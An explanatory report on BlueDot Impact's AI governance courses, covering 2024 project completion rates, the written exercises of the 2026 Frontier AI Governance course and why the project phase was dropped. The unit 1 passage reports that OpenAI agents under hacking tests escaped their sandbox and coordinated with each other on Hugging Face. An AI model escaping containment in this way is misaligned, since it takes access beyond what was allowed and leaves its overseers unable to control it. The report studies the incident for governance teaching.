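Whatever staff feedback did, more people were finishing projects on the alignment course. According to Jones, the share of participants who submitted one rose from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. Between the two 2024 rounds, the share of submissions rated high quality rose from 42% to 56%. (In the feedback experiment the figure works out at about 67%, so if both are right, at least a dozen weaker projects must have come from people outside it.)

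BlueDot had changed several things at once for the June round. It kept people in the same cohort, gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, set weekly goals, required more peer feedback and showed them examples of good projects. Jones thought these changes might have helped but didn't know which. There was no comparison group, so the June participants may simply have been keener. But participants often said that the main benefit of the project sessions was accountability, including having to set a weekly goal, so it is reasonable to guess that the check-ins helped.

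Staff comments on proposals also came too late for most people who never finished. Half of the participants, which must have been more than 60 people, submitted nothing, but only 15 of them were among the 81 in the experiment. Most of the rest had probably stopped before writing a proposal, or at least before the August cut-off. The governance course may have lost people at different points, since its project phase was a week shorter and its projects needed less programming.

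Jones wrote that BlueDot ultimately wanted to increase its graduates' impact, but used submissions and their quality as substitutes because impact was slow and very difficult to measure. More finished projects don't necessarily mean that participants learned more or went on to do useful work. Jones judged that most participants' research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, had gone from "poor" to "okay". Written communication was only slightly better than in March. Some participants and a facilitator thought that twenty hours was too little for a substantial project, and that several of BlueDot's project suggestions would take a beginner longer.

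## What written exercises does the course set in place of a project?

The 2026 course, Frontier AI Governance, has participants do a short written exercise in each unit instead of one long piece at the end. BlueDot Impact estimates that the whole course takes about 40 hours, over six days or six weeks. Each unit has four to five hours of reading and exercises, plus a two-hour video discussion in a small cohort led by a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance. The taught weeks of the 2024 course also took 40 hours, so the new course is about as long as the old one without its project phase.

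Reading fills most of that time. For unit 4, BlueDot estimates three hours and forty minutes of reading and about an hour for the exercise. If the other units are similar, participants spend six or seven hours writing over the whole course.

### From a briefing to a page of argument

The first exercise is about a security incident at OpenAI. In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. During the tests, the agents escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. According to BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, they ended up coordinating with each other on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Two months after the incident, OpenAI published the system card for its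 GPT-6 Astra model. A system card describes what a model can do and how the company tested it.

In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise*, participants write a 250-word briefing on the incident for one of three readers. A congressional staffer is preparing questions for a hearing and has five minutes to read it. A policy lead at a rival lab wants to know whether the lab's own safeguards and next system card would survive the same scrutiny. A journalist wants to know what is new and whether readers should worry. Each briefing must cover what happened, what METR could and couldn't establish, and whether the system card shows that OpenAI learned anything.

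That leaves about 80 words for each topic, so most of the work is deciding what to leave out. The staffer probably needs to know who found out about the incident and when, while the rival lab would care more about how the agents got out.

Unit 2 continues with the same incident in an exercise called "Map it out". According to BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, the map should show which institutions exist, how much power each has, how they depend on one another, and where there is an opening to build what is missing. BlueDot wants participants to separate the legal authority to act from the staff, access and technical skill needed to do it, and expects most institutions to have one without the other. A regulator might be entitled to demand a lab's records but employ nobody who can interpret them. The first reading is a Lawfare article on whether any existing law required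 the Hugging Face incident to be reported, and the article calls the answer "unclear".

In unit 3, participants compare whole strategies. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* assigns a report from IAPS, a think tank, that sorts nine strategies by whether governments or companies are in control and how centralised that control is. Participants then choose between two plans from a scenario called AI 2040. Plan S is an international moratorium on frontier AI development, while Plan A lets development continue under verified safety conditions. BlueDot Impact's *Face off* requires them to trace how each plan would lead to a good outcome and to identify its hardest requirement and its most serious way of failing. For a moratorium, the hardest requirement might be detecting a data centre that a government has hidden.

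Participants can reject both plans, but then they have to name a premise the plans share and say what follows from rejecting it. An obvious candidate is that rival governments can reach an agreement, which BlueDot assumes in the question. BlueDot also warns that the team that wrote both plans recommends Plan A. To make the contest fairer, it adds a summary of a draft treaty by MIRI, where Abecassis now works, as the case for a shutdown from people who want one. The unit's written exercise is listed in BlueDot Impact's *Argue it out (with yourself)*, whose title presumably means that participants argue for a proposal and then against it.

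The unit 4 exercise, "Governance Under Acceleration", covers the same strategies. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* asks what would happen to these strategies if AI greatly sped up research, including research on AI. If a plan required a three-month inspection before each new model, and progress became four times as fast, the labs could make a year's worth of today's progress during the inspection, and the inspectors might be testing for the wrong dangers. BlueDot also cautions that more code and more experiments don't necessarily bring proportionately faster progress, because people and computing power may still be bottlenecks. Participants therefore have to judge how much acceleration to plan for before they can say whether a strategy would still work.

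By unit 5, participants have to defend a position of their own in about a page. One question, in BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?*, is about models that anyone can download and run. Participants state their position, the best argument against it, and what would change their minds. They also check their answer against the strategy they preferred in unit 3. Someone who wanted tight government control of frontier AI, for example, would struggle to support unrestricted release, because nobody can recall a model once people have copies.

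The other question is whether to slow frontier development, and who should decide. In BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, participants can choose a way to restrain it or defend continuing step by step. Those who choose restraint must specify what it covers, who decides, on what evidence, and what would let work restart. They test their proposal against OpenAI's account of how it paced its own work, and answer the strongest objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom or from Nora Belrose, who argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire.

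A participant might propose that a regulator approve every training run above a certain size. Labs could respond by improving smaller models or moving the large runs abroad. A pause might also create an overhang, in which chips pile up while the regulator deliberates and progress jumps when work restarts. The participant would have to address these problems in one page and say whether any institution on the unit 2 map could do the regulator's job. That is a lot to fit in, but having to cover it makes it harder to write the kind of "plan to make a plan" that Hastings-Woodhouse found in the companies' safety frameworks. The readings include an appendix from Anthropic's current policy about competitors, the same subject as the footnote that Hastings-Woodhouse criticised in 2024.

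BlueDot's outline also lists three unfinished questions for this unit, on government control of AGI, the prospects for international governance, and the geopolitics of dangerous capabilities.

### The final plan

In the last exercise, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, participants write about their own future. They set aside one to two hours and write as many pages as they like, in bullet points if they prefer. BlueDot suggests spending 20 minutes on what they now believe, 15 on what needs to be done, and 25 on what they should do themselves.

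For the first part, participants describe where they think AI and its governance are heading, and how confident they are. They also name two or three uncertainties that, if resolved, would significantly change their view of what should be done. This is a useful test because many interesting uncertainties make no difference to what anyone should do. An example of one that does is how long there is to get AI governance right, since a law degree makes much more sense if there are years rather than months.

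In the second part, participants list three to five specific things that should happen. They ask whether anyone is already doing each one well and, if nobody is, whether they have found a real gap or a problem nobody can solve. They also identify the main bottleneck, such as money, talent, political will or technical knowledge.

Participants then assess what they can offer, using a long list from BlueDot that includes expertise, contacts, location, an existing audience, free hours, and whether they can manage without a salary. Some blunter questions are meant to stop them hedging. They have to choose one thing to work on for the next six months, decide how to spend a $1 million grant, and name three people they should be talking to but aren't. They also imagine looking back from 2030, once after a catastrophe and once after things have gone well. The document ends with a specific action for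 the next 30 days and a six-month plan for getting into a position to contribute.

For example, a lawyer who handles data breaches for a hospital might decide that companies should have to report serious AI incidents, and that the bottleneck is a shortage of people who can draft the rules. The 30-day action could be to write a two-page comparison of AI incident reporting with data breach law and send it to two people working on AI bills. The six-month plan might be to publish a longer version and apply for a policy fellowship.

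Next, participants ask their discussion group, their friends or Anthropic's AI model Claude for the strongest argument against the plan. Someone might tell the lawyer that legislators already have several good drafts and lack only votes. Participants share the document with their group for comments and submit it to BlueDot.

An hour or two is enough to write a first draft of a plan, but not to find out who is already working on a problem. The criticism could make up for this if the critics know the field. Other beginners often won't, so how useful the criticism is may depend a lot on whether the Teaching Fellow joins in.

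### How the exercises compare with a project

A 2024 project took about twenty hours including meetings, at least ten times as long as the unit 6 document. It also had to be something strangers could look at. The unit 6 document is meant for only a handful of readers, and few people would want to publish an honest account of their savings and weaknesses. The briefing or the unit 5 page could be edited into a writing sample, but an employer would learn much less from either than from Duus's paper or Jarvers's compliance tool.

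The short exercises are probably easier to finish than a project. On the June 2024 alignment course, half the participants never submitted their project. A participant who has a bad week on the new course can miss one exercise and still do the others. The briefing also gives participants practice at writing to a strict length for a busy reader, which policy staff often have to do.

The biggest reversal is that the course now ends with participants planning their next career move, which Drago discouraged them from doing for their 2024 project. BlueDot doesn't seem to have explained the change. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Drago wanted participants to spend the project's four weeks making something, and the new plan takes only an hour or two.

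### When the project phase ended

BlueDot was already teaching governance without a project in January 2025. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* describes a five-day course using an adapted curriculum, with two hours of independent study and a 90-minute discussion each day. Participants earned a certificate by attending all five discussions and completing the required study. BlueDot scheduled six rounds, the last starting on 24 February 2025. It still recommended the twelve-week course to people who couldn't spare 15 hours in one week, so the Fast-Track did not replace the project phase.

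The older curriculum was last updated in April 2025, according to BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025). That year BlueDot was also planning a new set of courses, each designed by experts, starting with governance in late 2025. BlueDot explained that OpenAI's o3 model had shown a shift in the pace of AI progress. It also said it had interviewed more than 50 experts about what was needed. BlueDot therefore probably dropped the project phase during 2025, as part of this redesign.

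Faster AI progress is a reason to update a course, but it doesn't explain why BlueDot Impact dropped the projects. BlueDot came closer to explaining this in a proposal for modular courses, where it planned to split off the project phase and the introductory weeks on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It argued that long courses lose more people because there is more time for something to go wrong. Participants who had an emergency halfway through also had more to repeat, and some never came back. Since courses were three months apart, others were reluctant to defer and might carry on with poor attendance.

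BlueDot had made the first split by early 2025, when the Fast-Track required an introductory course on transformative AI or an equivalent. But BlueDot's arguments support moving projects into a separate course, not abandoning them. It created such a course for technical work, and doesn't seem to have said why governance has no equivalent.

### Where participants can still do a project

BlueDot Impact describes the technical course, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, as 30 hours of work on a direct contribution to safety research or engineering, with weekly mentoring from an expert. The extra time and mentoring should help with the time and implementation problems of the 2024 alignment course. However, applicants need coding experience, and the work has to be technical. Duus's antitrust paper wouldn't fit, and John might not have met the coding requirement despite building a working map.

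Participants with the best Sprint projects present them online at BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*. Each gives a two- or three-minute talk, then leads a discussion with a smaller group who want to know more. The April 2024 governance round was due to end with a similar event.

Governance participants who want to do a project have to organise it themselves after the course. BlueDot suggests a project as one possible next step, alongside research, a policy job or further study, and points participants to its Rapid Grants and Career Transition Grants. A grant can cover a project's costs, but it doesn't provide the accountability of a weekly meeting and a cohort waiting to see a draft. BlueDot's AI Governance Club meets weekly, but its members discuss a paper rather than write one.

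The facilitator who wrote on the EA Forum that "what next?" was participants' biggest challenge wanted them to be able to try policy work before committing to another course or fellowship. Some participants already have long experience in fields such as diplomacy or defence. The facilitator often ends up suggesting they start a Substack, which at least gives them something tangible.

The same facilitator says that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, and that much writing on AI safety policy reviews the technical risks but avoids the difficult parts of putting a policy into practice. The unit 1 briefing partly addresses this criticism, since participants write for a staffer with five minutes to spare, but the staffer is imaginary and the briefing doesn't have to recommend a policy. The 30-day action in unit 6 could lead to real policy work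 if the participant finds someone who wants the help.

The facilitator tried to create such an opening with a competition at the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. Entrants used forecasts to write advice that a government could act on immediately. Judges with experience in areas such as national security, energy and AI policy graded the 29 policy submissions. The facilitator then planned to help the entrants with the best submissions get their advice to the relevant decision-makers.
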